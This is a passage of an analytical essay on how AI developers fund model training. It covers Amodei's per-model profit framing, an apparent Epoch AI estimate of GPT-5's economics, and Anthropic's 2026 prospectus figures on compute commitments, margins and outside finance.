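Amodei treats each model as a separate company. By that accounting, each model has brought in twice what it cost, even though the parent company's losses grow every year. The 2023 model cost $100 million and brought in $200 million, but while it was earning that revenue, the parent company was already spending much more on the next model.

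Suppose that each model returns r times its training cost in the following year, and that training costs grow g-fold each year. If last year's model cost T, the company takes in rT and spends gT on the next one, so its result for the year is

(r − g)T.

A model pays for itself when r is above 1, but the company makes a profit only when r is above g. In the table, r is 2 and g is 10, so each model pays for itself but the company doesn't make a profit.

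The example omits the cost of serving. Amodei acknowledged this to Collison and asked him to assume that the model still came out ahead. If revenue is twice the training cost, coming out ahead requires a gross margin above 50%. At the 33% that OpenAI had in 2025, a model that cost $1 billion to train would bring in $2 billion of revenue but only about $0.7 billion of gross profit, which would not repay the training cost. Collison suggested that models were paying back their training in nine to twelve months. Amodei declined to give figures but agreed that the business looked very viable model by model.

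He included serving costs when he spoke to Patel. In that example, a model costs $1 billion to train, earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, leaving $2 billion after training. But the next model costs $10 billion to train. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. Measured in gross profit, r is 3, so the company would break even if training costs only tripled each year. That is about how fast he thinks the industry's compute is growing.

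The old model's gross profit pays for only 30% of the new model's training, though, so investors or lenders have to supply the other $7 billion. Accounting by model gives them a reason to do so, because it shows that the earlier models paid off. It does not show that revenue can finance training while costs grow tenfold from one model to the next.

Amodei expects this growth to end because compute cannot keep tripling in an economy that he thinks might grow by 10 to 20% a year even with advanced AI. Developers would then spend about as much on each model as on the one before and make large profits. Models might also stop improving sooner, leaving a developer with one very expensive model that never earned back its cost. Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that the argument depends on every generation earning about twice its cost, so customers have to value each improvement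 enough to pay ten times more in total. Amodei thinks they will, and told Collison that a pharmaceutical company might pay about ten times as much for a model that works like a good doctoral student as for one that works like a good undergraduate.

Anthropic's results did not fit this pattern at first. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports an operating loss of $2.98 billion on revenue of $386 million in 2024, and of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, which implies total operating costs of about $3.4 billion and $12.7 billion. In December 2025 Anthropic projected a gross margin of around 40%, according to Sevilla and colleagues. If that was right for the year, gross profit in 2025 was about $1.8 billion, little more than half of the company's 2024 operating costs.

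In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's gross profit was about $13 billion, more than it spent in all of 2025. The comparison is somewhat generous, because work done in 2026 also contributed to the models on sale. Anthropic's loss shrank even though it spent nearly four times as much on compute as a year earlier. Its models earned far more, so r was catching up with g. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised.

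### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues used GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025, to test Altman's and Amodei's claims. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so they treated everything the company sold in those 127 days as one "GPT-5 bundle" and estimated its costs from press reports and staff data.

The study came out in January 2026. Its 6 March revision cites new information and feedback from people familiar with the matter. Copies of the January text are still online, so the study's gross margin figure appears as both 48% and about 30%.

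| GPT-5 bundle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1bn | $6bn |
| Serving compute | $3.2bn | $4bn |
| Gross profit | $2.9bn | $2bn |
| Gross margin | 48% | about 30% |
| Sales and marketing | $2.2bn | $0.5bn |
| Operating margin without R&D | −11% | −5% |
| R&D in the four months before launch | $5bn | $5bn |

Most of the change comes from OpenAI's serving bill for all of 2025, which Sevilla and colleagues estimated in January at about $7 billion. They multiplied that by the bundle's share of the year's revenue, a little under half, to get $3.3 billion. They then subtracted about $0.3 billion because serving had become cheaper relative to revenue, as OpenAI's compute margin on paying users rose from 56% in January 2025 to 68% in October. Finally, they added $0.2 billion for networking and similar costs.

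By March they had a report that OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was 33%, which implied a serving bill of $8.8 billion. The same method gave $4.1 billion for the bundle, or $4.3 billion with networking, this time with no deduction for cheaper serving. The larger bill accounts for roughly $0.8 billion of the increase and the dropped deduction for the other $0.3 billion. If serving did get cheaper towards the end of the year, the true margin was probably nearer 35%, well within their range of 25 to 45%. That range excludes the January estimate.

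The marketing estimate fell for a related reason. OpenAI reportedly spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, compared with $300 million in all of 2024. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the 2025 figure included compute for free users, so the January version had probably counted some of that compute twice. Removing the double-counted compute raised the operating margin even though the gross margin had fallen.

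The cost of serving free users also explains how Altman's claim about serving can be true. Of the more than $8 billion that OpenAI spent on serving in 2025, about $4.5 billion went to serving paying users. Subtracting only that amount leaves a margin of roughly 66% of revenue, twice the margin with free users included. The 66% figure is similar to OpenAI's compute margin, which Fortune (2025) reported had improved during the year.

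The evidence is weaker for Altman's claim about the company without training. After the costs of staff, marketing and offices, the GPT-5 bundle roughly broke even, with an estimated operating margin of −5% (range −30% to 10%). That excludes OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, reportedly about 20% of revenue, or another $1.2 billion. These results seem to fit "pretty close" but not "very profitable". About $1 billion of the costs was pay in shares, so OpenAI did somewhat better in cash terms.

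Including research makes the result clearly negative. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025: $8.3 billion on research compute, $4.6 billion on staff, and the rest on data, offices and other computing. They charge the bundle only for R&D between the release of an earlier model, o3, in April and the launch of GPT-5 in August, which came to about $5 billion. Gross profit over the next four months was $2 billion. In Amodei's terms, r was about 0.4, compared with 3 in his 2026 example.

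The choice of those four months is a convention. Counting work on the earlier reasoning models that OpenAI partly built GPT-5 on would raise its cost, while assigning some of the R&D to later models that will benefit from it would lower it. Leaving out researchers' pay would not change the conclusion, because research compute alone came to about $2.9 billion if it grew at the same rate as the rest of R&D. Even at the 75% margin in Amodei's example, revenue of $6 billion would have produced $4.5 billion of gross profit, less than the $5 billion of R&D.

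OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four months, but at the pace of late 2025 it would have needed ten to twelve to earn back $5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the quick replacement to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. They also counted GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, which brought in about $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months. Over the longer period, gross profit was about $4 billion and development costs were over $7 billion. They thought the GPT-5 family might break even with about three more months of sales.

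### How fast models age

GPT-5's short life is a possible objection to accounting by model. If a model loses its customers within months, the developer has to keep paying for new models just to hold its revenue, so the profit on the old model isn't really available for anything else. Patel suggested to Amodei that a developer that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Dubach adds that freely available models may catch up within about six months, before an expensive model has earned back its cost.

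A passage from Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by OnlyCFO, quantifies the objection. Models released in the six months to the end of September 2026 earned over 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue. When OnlyCFO counted half of Anthropic's R&D as cost of revenue, the gross margin for the first half of 2026 fell to about 55.5%.

The result depends heavily on the share of R&D charged. Charging half of it lowers a filed margin of around 80% by about 25 points, and charging all of it would leave roughly 30% of revenue for sales, resellers and administration. By the same method, OpenAI's position in late 2025 was much weaker. Charging the GPT-5 bundle with half of the $5 billion of R&D before GPT-5's launch lowers the bundle's gross margin from 30% to roughly −10%.

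The usual reply is that customers stay with a developer even when they change models. Anthropic's 80% figure describes which of its models customers were using, and a customer who switches from an old Claude model to a new one keeps bringing in revenue. Its prospectus puts net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much, even counting those who left or cut back. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to twelve months, but that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer because companies have built Anthropic's coding tool into their software and compliance procedures.

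The 900% retention figure is an average that a few very large customers can dominate. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The retention figure also excludes individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, who can leave easily. It covers a year in which Anthropic kept releasing better models, so we can't tell from it how many customers would have stayed if the releases had stopped.

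Billing data give a little outside evidence on how quickly customers change models. Willison (2026), a software developer, cites an index from the payment-card company Ramp that covers 70,000 businesses. In July 2026, 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models went to Opus 4.8 and 8.3% to Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, so the data end too early to show how fast customers left Opus 4.8 for it.

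Models become outdated, which weakens Altman's claim more than it weakens the break-even condition. He describes OpenAI with today's revenue and no training costs, but without new models that revenue would soon fall. The break-even condition already includes research compute, so it is the same whether accountants treat research as an investment or as upkeep.

Models age, however, so a developer has less freedom to cut training when money is short, because doing so puts next year's sales at risk. Amodei accepts that training has to continue even in his steady state, and says only that its cost will grow more slowly. This upkeep still counts as progress for a forecaster, because a model trained only to keep customers has to be better than the one it replaces. OnlyCFO mentions that AI systems might eventually do much of the research themselves and make each new model cheaper to build, which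 would ease the pressure on developers.

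## The case that capital and contracted chips set training budgets, not current margins

The chips a developer uses this year are mostly ones it ordered last year or earlier. The third view of training budgets therefore holds that a developer sets its total compute when it signs the contracts, based on its sales forecast and the money it can raise. When the chips arrive, its managers divide them between customers and researchers. On this view, the gross margin in the year of training determines neither how many chips the company has nor how many of them train models.

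### From forecast to delivery

A developer estimates how much customers will buy in a year or two, decides how large a model it wants to train by then, and works out how many chips it needs for both. It then signs a contract with a cloud provider or chip supplier, which has to find a site, electricity and the chips. Anthropic says it bought its recent capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware.

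In October 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to take up to a million of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips*, 2025). A month later it committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*). The minimum payments were to begin only in November 2026, and by then the minimum had grown to $44.9 billion.

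Anthropic's margins in 2025 could not have supported its compute spending. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute that year and earned about $4.6 billion. If Anthropic could have spent only its gross profit, it would have trained far less and could not have justified signing for tens of billions of dollars more.

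Anthropic pays for most of this capacity as it becomes available, regardless of demand, so when sales exceed the forecast, each dollar of compute brings in more revenue. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the rise probably reflects orders that turned out too small. Had Anthropic foreseen its 2026 sales, it would presumably have ordered more chips and reported a lower figure. It warns that margins can also narrow when new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

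Unexpected sales can even reduce training in the year they occur, as in Amodei's example, where higher demand raised the developer's profit but left less compute for research. A forecaster who looked only at that year's accounts would conclude that the developer could afford more training, even though it did less. The extra money can buy more compute only when new chips arrive, unless the company rents some at short notice.

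### What Anthropic has signed for

A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for future compute, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025, twelve times that year's revenue, to $265.6 billion six months later. Its amended prospectus of 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, including leases and contracts signed after September (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A further amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to Observer. Nearly all of the total is for compute and infrastructure.

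Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027. About half is payable through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and payments continue until 2045. Anthropic expects to pay another $150–175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. National Law Review compares the $900.9 billion with a table in the November amendment that lists only about $320 billion of obligations. The difference probably comes from leases on equipment not yet delivered and from deals signed in October.

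The table below lists the largest contracts with fixed or maximum amounts. The amounts are from Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the October prospectus, with Rijo's later figure for Google. Broadcom is a chip company that helps Google design TPUs, SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Nscale and Lambda are smaller firms that rent out Nvidia chips.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
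|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more from 2027 | Only on default |
| Google | About $121.3bn | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | To May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
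| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

Under the Amazon contract, which is typical of the stricter kind, Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. An earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus covered $518 billion of planned spending, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

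The $70.7 billion due in the coming year is slightly more than Anthropic's annual sales at their third-quarter rate, about $68 billion, and almost twice what it was then spending on compute, about $39 billion a year. Anthropic has therefore committed to next year's compute assuming that sales will keep growing fast. If sales stopped growing and its other costs stayed at their third-quarter level of about $23 billion a year (excluding a one-off charge for charity), it would need roughly $26 billion from savings or investors.

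Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's compute commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time, and expects heavy pressure on margins if demand slows. Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many large clients have no long-term contract and that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025.

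A slump would certainly hurt the operating margin, but the gross margin might still look healthy, because chips that customers didn't need would go to research and their cost would no longer count as cost of revenue. Training could then grow in a year when revenue fell, as long as the company had the cash to keep paying its suppliers. So the third view depends on capital as well as contracts.

### Who pays before the revenue arrives

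Anthropic has plenty of capital. It sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and Anthropic (2026) put its own proceeds at about $91.6 billion before fees. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reported that Nvidia was set to buy $10 billion of those shares and put the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion. The $117.6 billion from the two sales would pay for three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, or about twenty months at the rate of the payments due in the coming year.

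Most of the buyers in the private sale make chips or rent out computing, so part of their money will return to them as payment. Suppliers also lend to Anthropic more directly. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in convertible notes towards quarterly lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

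In a $63 billion deal announced in October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Anthropic gets the chips without first raising the money to buy them. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must cover the shortfall, up to about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, noted that guarantees like this may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

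OpenAI's plans depend even more on outside money. It expects $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030 and about $856 billion in spending on compute and infrastructure, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* puts other costs at $262 billion, which leaves a gap of $278 billion. After those costs, revenue would cover $578 billion of the compute and infrastructure spending, or 68%, and investors and lenders would have to supply the rest.

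The gap widened a great deal in eighteen months. The first three totals below are sums of yearly figures from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and the last two come from the Financial Times via Tom's Hardware. The two sets of figures may define cash flow slightly differently.

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Expected cash flow, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | +$14bn |
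| Third quarter of 2025 | −$69bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | −$179bn |
| May 2026 | −$305bn |
| September 2026 | −$278bn |

In early 2026, OpenAI lowered its long-run expectations for gross margin, from a goal of 70% by 2029 to a range of 52 to 67%, but raised its planned spending on compute. If margins set the budget, it should have planned to spend less. This is good evidence of what OpenAI wants to spend, but weaker evidence of what it will be able to spend, because its forecast cash burn depends on money that investors have yet to provide. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and expects to run out of it by 2028. It was discussing a new funding round in September, but Altman has ruled out a public share sale in 2026.

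Google and Meta don't need such rounds to keep training. Both earn most of their profit from advertising and can spend it on models whose own sales cover only part of the cost. In the bookkeeping identity, that money is part of F, outside finance, even though it never leaves the company. They could sustain thin or negative AI margins for years without having to cut training, as long as the advertising business held up and shareholders tolerated the spending. Google also profits from a competitor's training, since Anthropic is one of its largest chip customers.

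### How much outside money Anthropic has used

By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It had used only $9.4 billion, or 7%, of the money it raised. This is evidence against the view that capital sets the training budget, because a company that relied on investors' money for its spending would be unlikely to leave so much of it unspent.

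Investors paid for a little under a third of Anthropic's spending over the whole period to June 2026, but for none of it in the first half of 2026. Anthropic held about $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the following six months at positive $3.9 billion. It must therefore have used about $13 billion of investors' money by the end of 2025 and replaced some of it afterwards. Its revenue over the three years to the end of 2025 was only about $5 billion, so investors paid for roughly 70% of its spending in that period.

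The third view describes 2025 well, because Anthropic spent far more on compute that year than it earned. The view has to change to fit the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had the money to buy much more compute and customers who wanted more than it could supply, but could not get the chips in time at a price it liked. The size of its fleet in those months depended on contracts from 2024 and 2025, and neither its margin nor its cash balance could have changed it much.

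Cash may still have mattered as security. A supplier that builds a data centre for one customer on a ten-year contract needs to believe the customer will be able to pay, and $130 billion in the bank is reassuring. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew nearly fivefold and its cash and investments more than sixfold. But its annualized revenue also grew about fivefold, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $46 billion in the second quarter. We can't tell from these figures whether suppliers were responding to the cash or the sales, and investors were probably responding to the sales too.

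Expected margins therefore matter even if current ones don't. Investors paid $83 a share because they expect large profits later, and a company with poor prospects of earning them would raise less money and sign smaller contracts. Under Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, the same chips become more expensive if Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed conditions. The interest rate on the convertible notes would rise from 9% to 13%, and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

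### What a margin means when chips are short

Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In a shortage, gross margin is a poor measure of what serving customers costs because it leaves out opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same chips, such as research. Accountants don't record opportunity cost because it involves no payment.

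Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour under a long contract and brings in $15 an hour from customers, a gross margin of 80%. Suppose also that an hour of research on the same chip would improve the next model enough to add $12 to later profits. The company owes the $3 whichever job the chip does, so the rent doesn't affect the choice. Serving customers brings in $15 but gives up the $12 from research, so it is the better use by only $3 an hour, not by the $12 an hour of gross profit in the accounts.

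A company that divided its chips perfectly between serving customers and research would move them to the more valuable use until the last chip-hour was worth the same in both. It serves its best-paying customers first, so each further chip-hour of serving brings in a little less. Researchers give up their least promising experiments first, so each further chip-hour taken from research displaces slightly more valuable work. Once the two values are equal, serving one more customer gains the company nothing overall, however high its reported margin, because the research it gives up is worth just as much.

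The same reasoning roughly shows how much Anthropic values research. In the first half of 2026 it earned almost $7 for every dollar of compute that served customers, yet it used less than a third of its compute to serve them. If its managers were dividing the chips sensibly, they must have expected the last dollar of research compute to be worth several dollars in future. That estimate is probably too high, because $7 is an average and the customers Anthropic turned away might have paid less. Its managers may also protect research for reasons other than profit, such as fear of falling behind or wanting to do safety work.

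A chip shortage can also raise the reported margin. A developer without enough chips limits usage, has little reason to cut prices, favours the customers who pay most and rarely has idle machines. Suppose compute costing 30 would serve customers who pay 90, and compute costing another 20 would serve customers who pay only 30. If the developer has enough chips for only the first group, its gross margin is 67%. Serving both groups would raise revenue to 120 and gross profit from 60 to 70, but lower the margin to 58%. Tom's Hardware suspects that something like this has held down Anthropic's serving costs, in addition to real gains in efficiency.

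A forecaster who applies margins from a chip shortage to a year when chips are plentiful will therefore overestimate the share of training compute that AI revenue can pay for. It is uncertain how soon chips will become plentiful. Anthropic told prospective investors that it expects demand for advanced AI to exceed supply, and its large compute orders are partly a bet on that.

### The third quarter of 2026

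A chip shortage can also lower a developer's margin if the developer pays more to get chips quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations. It said the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Rijo gives the revenue and operating results, and the compute figures below are calculated from Observer's percentages.

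| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | +$5.4bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.5bn | $9.8bn | +$4.3bn |
| All other operating costs | $5.0bn | $7.7bn | +$2.7bn |
| Operating result | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn | −$1.5bn |

Compute spending rose from 48% to 58% of sales and took four fifths of the extra revenue. But the $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term compute, not just the premium Anthropic paid for ordering late. If that premium was at least 13% over long-contract prices, buying the same compute on long contracts would have eliminated the loss. At a 50% premium, it would have saved about $1.7 billion and left a profit of $1.1 billion.

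The donation charge affected the headline result at least as much. Without it, but with the expensive compute still included, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or about 8% of revenue, a similar share to the second quarter's. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay as well as the donations, shrank from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term compute. Adjusted operating profit still grew slightly in dollars.

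Short-term contracts supplied about half of the quarter's compute by cost, but somewhat less than half of the chips, because those chips were more expensive. This counts against the claim that orders placed a year or more ahead fix the size of the fleet. Anthropic enlarged its fleet within months by paying more for chips, and its current margin helped make that worthwhile. A developer that earns $7 from each dollar of serving compute can pay well over the long-contract rate for more chips and still make money, while one that earns $1.20 would lose money if the premium were more than 20%.

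OpenAI had already been through a similar period of thinner margins. Demand in 2025 exceeded its expectations, and it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. Its gross margin for the year was 33%, against a target of 46%, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it in its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct. In the meantime, its flexible contracts are getting larger. The SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. From early 2027 it can cancel on 90 days' notice, so it can decide whether to keep the chips based on what it is earning then.

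## What Anthropic's accounts show about serving costs

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times in November before selling its shares. The company had to state its cost of revenue, which outsiders had been estimating from press reports and leaked projections. The prospectus is the fullest public evidence of what a leading developer pays to serve its customers. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after serving costs, up from 12% a year earlier. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, called that figure one of the few real surprises in the prospectus, because most of the main numbers had already leaked.

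### Two half-years compared

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | 14-fold |
| Compute for all purposes | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | 3.8-fold |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | 2.3-fold |
| Gross margin | 12% | 85% | |
| Compute for free users (press estimate, at most) | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | 5.4-fold |
| Research compute (press estimate, at least) | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | 4.9-fold |
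| Research compute as a share of revenue | 103% | 36% | |

Revenue, total compute and cost of revenue are Anthropic's own figures. Tom's Hardware estimated the compute for free users and counted the rest as research compute. If free users had cost nothing, research compute would have been 113% of revenue in the first period and 40% in the second, so the estimate has little effect on the comparison.

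The margin rose because revenue grew 14-fold while cost of revenue little more than doubled. Anthropic earned $1.14 of revenue per dollar of cost of revenue in early 2025 and $6.84 a year later, six times as much. If prices and the mix of models had stayed the same, this would have required six times as many tokens from each dollar of serving compute. Cheaper chips, more efficient models and fuller batches probably explain part of the increase. Customers may also have moved to models with a wider gap between price and serving cost, and in a chip shortage Anthropic could favour the best-paying work. Nobody can separate these causes without knowing how many tokens the company sold.

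The figures in the table come from unaudited interim accounts, and Rijo notes that the interim accounts in the November version are unaudited too. Auditors do check the annual accounts in a prospectus, so the revenue and operating loss for 2025 are more reliable. OnlyCFO points out that Anthropic used Grant Thornton, a firm outside the four that audit most large companies. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that the American securities regulator has not judged the document's accuracy. The unaudited figures may still be reliable, since a company that misstates its results in a prospectus risks lawsuits from the people who bought its shares. But the 85% margin depends on how Anthropic divided its compute, and no auditor has yet given an opinion on the accounts for that period.

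### Why the training share fell as the margin rose

As Anthropic's margin rose by 73 points, its research compute fell from 103% of revenue to 36%, though a forecaster might have expected that share to rise. The bookkeeping identity, in which research compute equals the self-financed share of revenue plus outside finance, helps to explain the fall. The table below applies it to the figures above and to Anthropic's operating losses of $2.14 billion and $693 million.

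| As a share of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin (m) | 12% | 85% |
| Other costs (O/R) | 93% | 53% |
| Self-financed share (s) | −81% | 32% |
| Outside finance needed (F/R) | 184% | 4% |
| Research compute (T/R) | 103% | 36% |

In early 2025, revenue did not cover serving and running costs. Investors paid for all the research compute and much of the rest, so the training share could exceed 100%. A year later, revenue paid for nearly all the research compute. The self-financed share rose by 113 points, 73 from the better margin and 40 from other costs growing more slowly than sales. Excluding the $2.2 billion of share-based pay in those other costs, the self-financed share in the first half of 2026 would have been about 46%, above the 36% of revenue that Anthropic spent on research compute.

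Anthropic's need for outside money fell by more than its self-financed share rose. The company had plenty of investors' money to keep research compute at 103% of revenue. That would have meant buying $16.8 billion of research compute in the first half of 2026, almost three times what it bought. The delay between ordering and receiving chips made this practically impossible, and Anthropic also needed chips to serve its customers.

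Research compute still grew about fivefold in a year. Total compute grew 3.8-fold, close to the fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's compute spending that Epoch AI reports in *The finances of AI*. Growth at that pace began when revenue barely covered serving costs and continued when margins were high, so the amount of compute seems to have depended little on the margin at the time. Revenue growth accounts for most of the drop in the training share.

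Anthropic's sales were $15.1 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Serving paying customers took 9 cents of each extra dollar, so the margin on the extra sales was about 91%, higher than the reported 85%. But less than a third of the extra revenue, 31 cents per dollar, went to research compute. Another 50 cents went to all other costs, and the remaining 10 cents reduced the loss.

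The 31 cents is not a fixed rule. Anthropic had ordered most of those chips before it knew how much it would sell, and a developer with more chips arriving might have spent more of the same dollar on research. Still, a forecast that assumed every extra dollar of revenue went to training would have overstated the increase in Anthropic's research compute roughly threefold.

### What the gross margin leaves out

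The table below divides each $100 of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 among its costs. Most rows use figures from Tom's Hardware. The research and development total, about $9.7 billion, follows from OnlyCFO's calculation that counting half of it as cost of revenue would lower the gross margin to about 55.5%.

| Cost | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $15 |
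| Partner fees and marketing | $19 |
| Compute for free users, at most | $4 |
| Research compute, at least | $36 |
| Other research and development, mainly pay | $23 |
| Administration and everything else | $7 |
| Total | $104 |

Partner fees and marketing are the largest cost that comes with each sale but isn't deducted in the gross margin. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic kept 66% of revenue after these costs, up from 2% a year earlier. The cost of serving free users doesn't seem to have been deducted from the 66%, because reported sales and marketing costs rose about 16-fold, which fits the other figures only if they include free use. After deducting free use as well, Anthropic kept about 62% of revenue.

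Most of this money goes to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's Claude models. A commenter on OnlyCFO's article found that fees to these partners had risen by $2.7 billion, and estimated that the fees made up about three quarters of all sales and marketing spending. He noted that Anthropic pays the same companies for both compute and distribution.

Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, notes that Anthropic records these sales gross. If it had recorded them net and the fees were about $2.7 billion, revenue would have been $13.6 billion, the margin 82%, and research compute 44% of revenue instead of 36%. Recording sales gross therefore makes little difference to the margin, but a forecaster who applied Anthropic's 36% share to a company that records sales net would underestimate its training budget.

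Staff are another cost outside the margin, and they have taken up a smaller share of Anthropic's revenue as sales have grown. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives personnel costs of $1.71 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or 10% of revenue, compared with $489 million, or 35%, a year earlier. Personnel costs were slightly lower than the second quarter's $1.86 billion because some employees' share options had fully vested and Anthropic had no more expense to record for them. A new round of awards could push the figure up again.

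Anthropic counts its employees' use of Claude as research. How much compute this takes is unknown, but it is probably not trivial, since the company merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude, according to PitchBook. If internal use took a fifth of research compute, training and experiments would have cost 29% of revenue instead of 36%. Some internal use has little to do with research, such as use by the finance or legal department. Under a stricter definition, that part would be a running cost, and the compute that goes into better models would be smaller than the table suggests.

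The most awkward gap in Anthropic's accounts is that they don't disclose how the company divides the cost of its shared compute between serving customers and research. Outsiders can only test how much a different rule might matter. Moving a tenth of all compute, about $0.9 billion, from research to cost of revenue would cut the gross margin by 5.5 points, to about 80%. For the margin to fall to 60%, Anthropic would have to count 73% of all compute as cost of revenue, while its figures imply at most 27%. Even if it counted all compute, including training, about 45% of revenue would remain. A different rule could take several points off the 85% margin, but serving would still be very profitable.

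Moving that tenth of compute would also lower the self-financed share and the training share by 5.5 points each, leaving the need for outside money unchanged.

Some of the revenue may also not last. OnlyCFO reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, mostly companies using Claude's answers to improve their own models. That would be about $2 billion over nine months. If the chips serving those customers stood idle after they were cut off, gross profit would fall by nearly as much as revenue. In a shortage, though, Anthropic could presumably sell that capacity to other customers.

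### Quarter by quarter

Anthropic's quarterly compute figures combine serving, research and free use. Their ratio to revenue is useful to track over time, but as Sacra warns, it "does not establish a gross margin". The 2026 figures below come from the prospectus as Sacra reports it. The 2025 quarterly figures are calculated from the annual and nine-month totals and the growth rates in Hindustan Times, and are accurate to within a few percentage points.

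| Quarter | Revenue | All compute | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38bn | $0.94bn | 250% |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79bn | $1.39bn | 176% |
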